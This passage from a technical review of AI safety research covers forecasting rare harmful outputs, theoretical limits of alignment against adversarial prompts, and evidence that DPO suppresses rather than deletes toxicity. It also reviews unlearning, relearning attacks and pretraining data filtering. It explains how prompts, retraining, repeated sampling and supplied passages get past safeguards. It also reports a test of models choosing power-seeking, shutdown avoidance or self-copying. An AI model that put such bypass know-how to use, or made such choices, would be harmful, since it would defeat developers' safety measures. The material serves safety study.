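- The worst-query risk is the highest harm probability among the n prompts.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once.

The measures can disagree, as two invented sets of 10,000 prompts show.

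| Measure | One prompt at 30%, the rest at 0.001% | Every prompt at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 30% | 0.01% |
| Behaviour frequency (threshold 10%) | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 37% | 63% |

The second set looks much safer by the first two measures but is more likely to produce a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high probability of harm.

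#### The extrapolation step by step

The method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, uses only the most dangerous test prompts:

1. Measure the harm probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is about −2.6 for one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%, and it has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test prompts that score at least as high. Among 1,000 test prompts, S is 0.001 for the highest score and 0.01 for the tenth.
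3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points. The slope a is negative, since high scores are rare.
4. For a deployment with n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), which is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

The same line gives the other two measures. The behaviour frequency is 1/n, where n is the value at which the forecast reaches the threshold. The aggregate risk comes from simulating prompts, using the test data for ordinary ones and the line for the rare dangerous ones.

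On this line, log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the top 1% of test prompts begins at a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. It then falls by another third for each further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

All 1,000 prompts in a test could therefore look almost harmless, even though the forecast for a million prompts includes one that fails about one time in fifteen.

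The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which log S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue for this type by analogy with training. A language model's loss falls predictably as training grows, and searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

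### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main test, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about dangerous biological agents. For each chemical and question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. The researchers removed any prompt that already contained the key word of the answer.

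Sampling enough answers to all these prompts would have taken a great deal of compute, so the researchers instead calculated the model's probability of giving one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which takes a single pass through the network. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. The published errors are averages over all four models, so they do not show how much tuning lowered the risk or whether tuned models are easier to forecast than base models.

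The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table converts the average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors, so a value of 10 means that forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low.

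| Measure | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The typical error was 47, although 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore has a good chance of getting a useful answer, but also a substantial chance of getting a very bad one. The typical error fell from about 105 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%.

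The Gumbel-tail method also tends to overestimate risk, which is better for safety work than underestimating it. It underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger. Jones and colleagues point out that both methods are biased, since an unbiased one would be too low about half the time.

The behaviour-frequency tests instead used the probability of the key word after the model had written the preceding words of the sentence. This is much higher than the probability of the whole sentence, so the researchers could study thresholds from 10% to 90%. They made forecasts for cases where the test set gave almost no sign that any prompt would cross the threshold. The baseline slightly underestimated extreme scores, which led it to enormously underestimate how many prompts would cross the threshold.

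#### Sampled answers instead of one fixed sentence

The probability of one sentence may be a poor guide to the probability of harm, and Angell and colleagues criticise Jones and colleagues' reliance on handcrafted outputs. The criticism applies to the main tests, but Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled answers. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 10,000 prompts, usually sampled 100 answers to each, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word.

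The forecasts were much more accurate here, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. Using the highest harm probability in the test set as the forecast gave a typical error of a factor of about 3. When the worst prompt's harm probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% at deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. The forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples, which made the task easier. A key word is also a crude sign of useful instructions, since a refusal could mention it too.

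Angell and colleagues tried a similar prediction with their importance-sampling estimates. If a share F of prompts has a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests and reliably predicted the results for the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had some wordings in both parts. The test therefore shows that the estimates can predict results for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting results for new requests.

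#### Misaligned choices

The method also worked for behaviour no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business writes to give a model its role. The roles ranged from sales to medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere.

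Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice had a typical error of about 15%, compared with about 30% for the baseline. The errors were this small partly because these probabilities were often already high. They rose to about 55% and 90% when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option more likely than not. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure. The researchers caution that a model's choice between two listed options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

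### Extending the line to billions of prompts

The largest deployments in these tests were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. A day of ChatGPT traffic, at 3 billion prompts, is three million times the size of a 1,000-prompt test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such volumes because the extra distance is modest on a logarithmic scale. But the line is fitted to the ten highest scores among the 1,000 prompts, which cover only the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, a single factor of ten. A forecast for 3 billion prompts extends that line by more than six further factors of ten.

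Small errors in the slope then change the forecast a great deal. If the top 0.1% of test prompts in the earlier example had begun at 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the two points would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.3% for 100,000 prompts, rather than 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts still vary with the test prompts drawn. In a separate experiment on choosing between two models to write attack prompts, they found that the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for longer extrapolations. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checking how well each type of extreme-value distribution fits.

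The most important assumption is that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Extreme value theory can predict how bad the worst of a billion similar prompts will be, but it cannot predict the response to a kind of prompt that the test set could never contain. Suppose a new use of a chatbot accounts for one prompt in 10,000, and 1% of the answers to those prompts are harmful. At 3 billion prompts a day, this use would produce 3,000 harmful answers daily, and a forecast based on older prompts would include none of them.

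Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues also propose monitoring the highest harm probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as prompts arrive. This monitoring would pick up gradual changes in how people use a model. It offers less protection against people who study the model's refusals and adjust their prompts, because each adjustment changes the distribution the forecast depends on.

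## How prompts can raise a small probability

The harm probabilities measured so far are for prompts that testers wrote or that ordinary users might send. Someone who wants a harmful answer can add text to the prompt to make one more likely. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a few added sentences can turn a one-in-a-billion behaviour into the model's usual behaviour.

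### A model as a mixture of two parts

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. It treats the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

P(text) = w P₋(text) + (1 − w) P₊(text)

The mixture has an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊, and w is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The idea comes from the training data, which combines polite and abusive sources. Generating a text from the mixture is like picking P₋ with probability w, or P₊ otherwise, and then drawing the whole text from that part.

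A prompt s is the beginning of such a text, so it gives evidence about which part the text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved part become

odds after the prompt = w/(1 − w) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

and the model draws its next sentence from the two parts in these proportions. In the Bayesian reading of preference tuning described earlier, the reference model was the prior and the reward was the evidence. Here tuning sets the prior, w, and the prompt supplies the evidence.

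The number d measures how easy it is to tell the parts apart. In a text drawn from P₋, each new sentence raises the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by more than d on average, however long the text already is. The table shows what happens if w is 10⁻⁹ and each sentence raises the logarithm by exactly 5.

| Sentences in the prompt | Factor on the odds | Weight of the ill-behaved part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
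| 1 | 148 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 22,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.33% |
| 4 | 490 million | 33% |
| 5 | 72 billion | 98.6% |

A tester who stopped after two sentences would probably see nothing wrong.

### How long a prompt suffices

Suppose the ill-behaved part's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt. Theorem 1 then states that, for any ε above zero, some prompt of

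(1/d) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score for the next sentence below γ + ε.

The logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than dn over texts of n sentences drawn from P₋, so at least one text must have a ratio above exp(dn). Wolf and colleagues then show that the model's expected score after a prompt s differs from the ill-behaved part's by at most 2 × (1 − w)/w × P₊(s)/P₋(s). If a prompt with that ratio has the stated length, P₊(s)/P₋(s) is at most εw/4, so the difference is below ε.

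For w = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.1, the three logarithms are 20.7, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 24.4. About 1.2 sentences are therefore enough at d = 20, and about 4.9 at d = 5. The next table keeps ε at 0.1 and varies w.

| w | Sentences at d = 20 | Sentences at d = 5 | Sentences at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 | 4.9 | 24.4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.6 | 6.3 | 31.3 |

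Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it by only 6.9/d sentences, because that length depends on the logarithm of w. This is about a third of a sentence at d = 20 and 1.4 sentences at d = 5. The same reduction would prevent 99.9% of the failures that happen by chance in ordinary use, so shrinking is a much weaker defence against deliberate prompting than against accidents.

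If w is zero, log(1/w) is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. No amount of evidence can raise odds that start at zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a method that weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, likewise argue that no amount of reweighting can delete a behaviour.

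Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might protect a well-tuned model. But their formula gives a prompt length sufficient to elicit the unwanted behaviour, and a shorter prompt might also work, so a developer can't use the formula to set a safe limit.

#### Best-of-N and protective instructions

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, adds only log N to the sum in the brackets. With N = 100, this adds 0.2 sentences at d = 20 and 0.9 at d = 5. The procedure returns an ill-behaved answer only if all N draws come from the ill-behaved part, which is very unlikely while that part has a small weight. But once a prompt has raised the weight to 99.9%, all 100 draws come from it 90% of the time. This holds even though the proof assumes a perfect scorer, which always prefers an answer from the well-behaved part.

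Developers often place fixed instructions before the user's text to encourage good behaviour. In the mixture, these instructions are evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user needs more text to outweigh them. Under further assumptions, the amount of extra text needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect, so a user who starts with too little text needs more in later turns.

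### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used as a stand-in a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, a model that had undergone RLHF. They trained the copy on statements showing unwanted behaviour. They did this for two themes, agreeableness and attitudes to immigration. They then prompted the original model with text generated by the copy.

If the mixture view is right, the original's predictions should move towards the copy's as the prompt grows, and the switch should come after about log(1/w)/d sentences. On agreeableness, the KL divergence between the two models fell, and a line fitted to the first three sentences predicted the switch after about three. The researchers also sampled 32 answers after each sentence of ten prompts and judged each answer by its first sentence. All the answers were still good after one sentence of prompt, but the share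 of good answers then fell at roughly the predicted length. The model's default protective instructions delayed the fall by about one sentence.

Across their experiments, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/w) to be between 18 and 30 (w between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸) and d to be between 5 and 20. These estimates are rough because the copy is not a real component of the original, and the line they fitted comes from an upper bound on the divergence.

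The value d = 20 also comes from a separate measurement, in which the statements had a plainer format and the original chat model did not switch when it received the copy's text. The figure of 1.2 sentences therefore combines a w from one set-up with a d from another. In the set-up where the model did switch, d was nearer the lower end of the range, so 4.9 sentences is the more realistic figure.

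### Whether tuning makes the parts easier to distinguish

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the version of Llama 2 13B without chat tuning and estimated d at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the tuned model's value. They conjecture that RLHF lowers w but raises d, which could make a behaviour rarer in normal use but easier to bring out with a prompt. For example, if tuning lowered w from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ and raised d from 1.5 to 7.5, the sufficient prompt length at ε = 0.1 would fall from 5.5 sentences to 3.3, even though the behaviour would be ten million times rarer.

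The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Only the untuned model's prompts had the plainer format, so the difference in d may partly reflect the format. The untuned model also gave bad answers after a single sentence, while the tuned model still gave none. Tuning delayed the change in behaviour, but the change was more abrupt.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) offer a more direct test in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They derived a formula for how quickly a model does this, with separate terms for a behaviour's prior weight, the probability the model gives to examples of it, and how much the model learns from each example. They then fitted the formula to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

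The tuned version had a lower prior on unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples in the prompt, the estimated weight of those behaviours still approached its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning reduced the prior but not the model's ability to learn the behaviour from context. This supports the first half of the conjecture, that w falls, but leaves open whether d rises.

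Heavier tuning may change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five sources, then tuned them to favour one source. A little supervised training mostly changed the prior weights of the sources. More supervised training also damaged the models' predictions for the four disfavoured sources, and DPO changed the predictions for all five.

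Arora and colleagues' formula fits the data, but so do formulas with no Bayesian basis. Across seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, its average error was 0.163, while three alternatives had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. In the small models, it was the best of the four at extrapolating from the first 5% of a learning curve. The team says it has not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

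### Why a positive probability is not enough

The softmax in an ordinary language model gives every text a probability above zero, but this does not guarantee that w is above zero. In a mixture, the model must give each text at least w times the probability that P₋ gives it, and the same w must hold for texts of every length.

Suppose a model gives each insulting sentence at most a hundredth of its probability under P₋, no matter how many insults came before. It then gives a text of n insults at most 10⁻²ⁿ times the text's probability under P₋. w is therefore at most 10⁻²ⁿ for every n, so it must be zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. The model truncates nothing, since it can still produce any insult, but its next sentence is an insult at most 1% of the time, however many insults the prompt contains.

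Preference tuning could in principle produce a model like this. In an earlier example, the reference model broke off and refused after a harmful opening only 1% of the time, yet the tilted optimum refused almost every time. If the reference model's refusal rate stays at 1% however long the harmful text gets, the tilted optimum keeps refusing too. But in a strict two-part mixture, refusals come from the well-behaved part, whose weight keeps falling as the harmful text grows. For any fixed reward gap, a long enough harmful text therefore makes refusals too rare for the tilt to restore.

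A prompt's effect therefore depends mainly on whether bad text in the context keeps making further bad text more likely. Llama 2's behaviour depended on the format. In the plainer format, the divergence between the copy and the original stayed at about 20 or more per sentence. If that continued for ten sentences, the copy's weight within the original could be at most exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the theorem would guarantee a switch only after slightly more than ten sentences. Each further sentence that the model resisted would delay the guaranteed switch by about one sentence. The recovery training described earlier also pushes a model towards resisting bad text at every step.

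The theorem also requires the ill-behaved part to score badly on average after every possible prompt, even a request for a recipe. The result covers only the next sentence, so a model could produce one bad sentence and then correct itself. The split into two parts is also not unique. Choosing a more extreme ill-behaved part usually gives a smaller w and a larger d, so neither number is a fixed property of the model.

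### Evidence that accumulates more slowly

Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence need not stay constant. If the nth sentence supplies at least d/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, then n sentences supply at least d × n^(1−η), which still grows without limit. With η = 0.5, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the sufficient length rises from 4.9 sentences to about 24 for w = 10⁻⁹, and from 6.3 to about 39 for w = 10⁻¹². Shrinking a behaviour then gives more protection than under the original theorem. If the evidence per sentence fell faster than 1/n, the total would be bounded, and a small enough w would be safe at any prompt length.

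*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements consistent with this slower growth. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, and put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, all fitting one persona, such as a narcissist. As they added examples, the probability of an answer that fit the persona rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They modelled the log-odds of such an answer as a constant plus a multiple of n^(1−η), where n is the number of examples.

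They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations, to push the network towards or away from the persona. This shifted the constant term, much as a change in w would. Their formula predicted how many examples it took for the persona to take over, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values.

That correlation comes from testing new steering strengths on personas already used to fit the formula, so it does not show that a developer could predict the switch for an untested behaviour. The experiments also used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the theory covers only a choice between two alternatives. Still, the results support the central Bayesian claim that prior and evidence add on a logarithmic scale, and they give a reason to doubt that each sentence adds the same amount.

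### Theories without a mixture

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming an ill-behaved part. They divide a prompt into a concept (the subject of the request) and a query (how the request is phrased). They assume that the concept determines which answers are possible, that the query changes only their probabilities, and that an adversary can change only the query. They argue that if alignment leaves harmful answers in the support, developers cannot prevent every query that elicits those answers.

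Their proof also assumes that most possible outputs are relevant to the concept. A softmax with no sampling cut-off violates this assumption because it gives every irrelevant text some probability. The theory fits better if "possible" outputs are only those left after a cut-off, which can remove harmful answers as well as irrelevant ones.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) instead looks for the cause of jailbreaks in the network's structure, specifically in directions along which changing the input turns a refusal into an answer.

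### Finding such a prompt

Theorem 1 proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that it is easy to find. The proof obtains one by drawing text from P₋, which no user can do directly. Wolf and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, which shows that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ work if the evidence doesn't vary too much from text to text. With w = 10⁻⁹, ε = 0.1 and the values they measured for agreeableness, a text of just over five sentences would succeed at least 90% of the time. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that text from an approximation of P₋ can be enough.

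The theorem does not cover how often people write such prompts by accident, which a developer would also want to know. A prompt can also raise the risk without containing any ill-behaved text. One of the ordinary paraphrases described earlier multiplied the estimated odds of a harmful answer from Phi-4 by about 300 million, nearly as much as a sentence of ill-behaved text does at d = 20.

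## Removing a behaviour from the weights or from the output

When a short prompt makes a one-in-a-billion behaviour common without teaching it, the network must already have contained most of what the behaviour requires. Researchers have therefore looked inside tuned networks to see what preference tuning leaves behind. Developers who want a stronger safeguard than a low probability can try to keep a behaviour out of the weights from the start, remove it afterwards, or block it before it reaches the user.

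### Toxicity in GPT-2 after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared GPT-2 medium before and after DPO training to reduce toxic language. They first trained a simple classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal vectors. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, and they took its weights as a direction in that vector space that corresponds to toxicity.

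GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. The network takes the inner product of the key with its current internal state, and the larger the result, the more of the value it adds to that state. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose value vectors pointed in the toxic direction and raised the scores of swear words and insults.

They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations until the model stopped improving, after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score from an automatic detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity on Wikipedia articles rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

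The toxic neurons were still there after tuning, and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Small changes across many layers shifted the internal state away from the toxic neurons' keys, so the network added less of their values.

To check this explanation, the researchers adjusted a few of the tuned model's weights so that the toxic neurons responded more readily. This raised the toxicity score back to 0.458 without further training, which is the study's strongest evidence that DPO had bypassed the behaviour rather than deleting it. The similarity of the weights is weak evidence on its own, because equally small shifts had more than halved the toxicity.

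Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found it incomplete. In each untuned model, they set chosen neurons to their average activity after DPO and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Untuned, with only the 256 most toxic neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 |
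| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. The rest came from slight shifts in all the neurons of this type. A little over half of them moved the internal state away from the toxic direction and the others moved it towards that direction, but the net effect was to reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues corrected the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but they also found that the neurons' value vectors again barely changed, so the original machinery survives. They used greedy decoding throughout, so their scores do not measure how often the tuned models would produce toxic text when sampled.

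Both groups suspect that the KL penalty keeps the weight changes small. This remains a conjecture, because the penalty applies to the model's outputs, and a network can keep similar outputs with quite different weights. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly describes safety fine-tuning in general as often a suppressive "wrapper" over capabilities the model still has.

### Further training in the opposite direction

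If the old behaviour is still in the weights, a little more training should bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite.

The scores for good behaviour fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Models that had seen more good examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Ji and colleagues call this rebound. It was stronger in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training (comparing 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

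Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor of its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. They prove that when one model fits a large dataset and a small one, adding a little data worsens the fit to each in inverse proportion to its size. If the pre-training data is a million times larger than the tuning data, the fit to the tuning data worsens roughly a million times as fast. The theorem assumes that the model fits all the data together and that the data follows a particular statistical distribution. In practice, models are trained on the datasets one after another, so the result is better read as an analogy than as a prediction.

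The experiments also used supervised training on examples, not RLHF or DPO, and the models were small by current standards. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues found that, in all 27 comparisons, training a model back towards an earlier stage of its own tuning gave a lower loss than training it forward. Some differences were tiny, the smallest being 0.0002, and a lower loss can also mean that the earlier model's text was easier to predict.

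Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, but a user who can only send messages to a chatbot cannot retrain it. A company that adapts a public model to its own documents may weaken the safety tuning without meaning to.

### Filtering the pre-training data

If a network never learned a fact, there is nothing to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biological threats.

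Their filter first checked documents against a list of keywords. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two keywords and passed immediately, and the strict version discarded the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the final stage of training, which lowered the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

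The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. A model could get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

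The filtered models still lacked most of the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. One of these safeguards, circuit breaking, trains the network to scramble its internal vectors when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking quickly, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and suggest that good training text might be harder to obtain than computing power.

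A filtered model also gives harmful answers a positive probability, but it can get their content right only by chance. If a set of instructions depends on ten facts and the model gets each one right 1% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 10⁻²⁰. A prompt that makes the model more likely to answer does not make those facts more likely to be correct, which is the main advantage of missing knowledge over a learned refusal.

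However, a prompt can supply the facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and preceded each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well, while circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages. Combining the two methods protected better against several kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage containing the answer.

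Filtering also seems to work poorly for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Earlier attempts to remove toxic text from pre-training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate after safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but can become rude or compliant with harmful requests without seeing any particular document. If they are right, filtering may prevent a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen but will not reliably stop it from insulting users.

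They also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. This did not help convincingly, and training on these documents often raised the filtered models' test scores.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding a document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens, then either kept those tokens as context without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a blank marker.

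The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on medical licensing questions, and token filtering made correct answers to everyday health questions 10 to 20 times less common, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

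Filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. It also affected how easily the models learned to refuse. After training on example refusals, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

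Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal was easy to learn after token filtering because the model only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one removed subject and refuse another.

These results come from small models and a harmless subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the question to protein models. It trains models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measures how much computation it takes to restore the lost ability. The paper also notes a gap in the evidence from an earlier genome model, Evo 2. Researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on viral genomes that its developers had left out, but without an unfiltered version for comparison,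 nobody can tell how much the filter had achieved.

### Unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training. Unlearning methods instead try to remove unwanted knowledge or abilities from a finished model. The developer collects a forget set, which contains examples of what to remove, and a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should keep.

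Gradient difference trains the model to have a high loss on the forget set and a low loss on the retain set. The loss on a text grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so this objective favours truncation. Maximum-entropy unlearning instead makes the next-token predictions on the forget set as even as possible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the target probability for each token is 1 in 50,000 rather than zero. A third method, RMU, pushes the network's internal vectors for the forget set towards a random direction.

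#### Leaks under repeated sampling

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearned models still produce content they were meant to forget. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers to a question. Models that seemed to have forgotten the content under greedy decoding leaked more as k increased, across three benchmarks and nearly all methods and sampling settings. Once the sampler drew the first token of a suppressed answer, the model gave the remaining tokens high probability. Unlearning, like ordinary safety tuning, had apparently acted mostly on the beginning of the answer.

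Such leaks don't always come from retained knowledge. In one example, models were asked for the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666. All three unlearned models gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 samples, but so did a model retrained without the forget set, which probably guessed a number close to the old one. A leak rate is therefore informative only when compared with that of a model that never learned the material.

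Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose repeatedly sampling answers from the current model during unlearning and adding the most revealing ones to the forget set. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious facts, this almost eliminated leaks in 128 samples per question. If none of the 128 answers to a question leaks, the leak probability for that question could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

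#### Relearning and longer conversations

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), the most comprehensive adversarial test of current methods found that unlearning was no more robust than safety fine-tuning, and that both mostly obscured the knowledge. The survey says this is likely in part because negative preference optimisation, a common unlearning method, leaves the weights in a narrow valley of the loss, where slight changes are enough to bring the knowledge back. Researchers have tried to find wider valleys by training against the worst small change in the weights.

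Conversation alone can also weaken unlearning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Many unlearning methods failed once the prompt included earlier dialogue or asked the model to correct itself. Stronger unlearning was more robust but made ordinary answers worse.

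Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, find that reported success at unlearning depends on which data the developer retains and which recovery tests the researchers run. They add that testing a model alone cannot show that something has been removed from a larger system. A chatbot with a search tool or a stored memory may still retrieve what the developer erased from the weights, and a later update may teach the model the same material again.

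### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

In principle, a developer could tune a model until its outputs match those of a model that never learned the unwanted ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this would remove the ability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. Korean stood in for the unwanted ability.

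They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. The bilingual model seemed to have forgotten Korean, judging by its outputs on this text. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained on the same English-only predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

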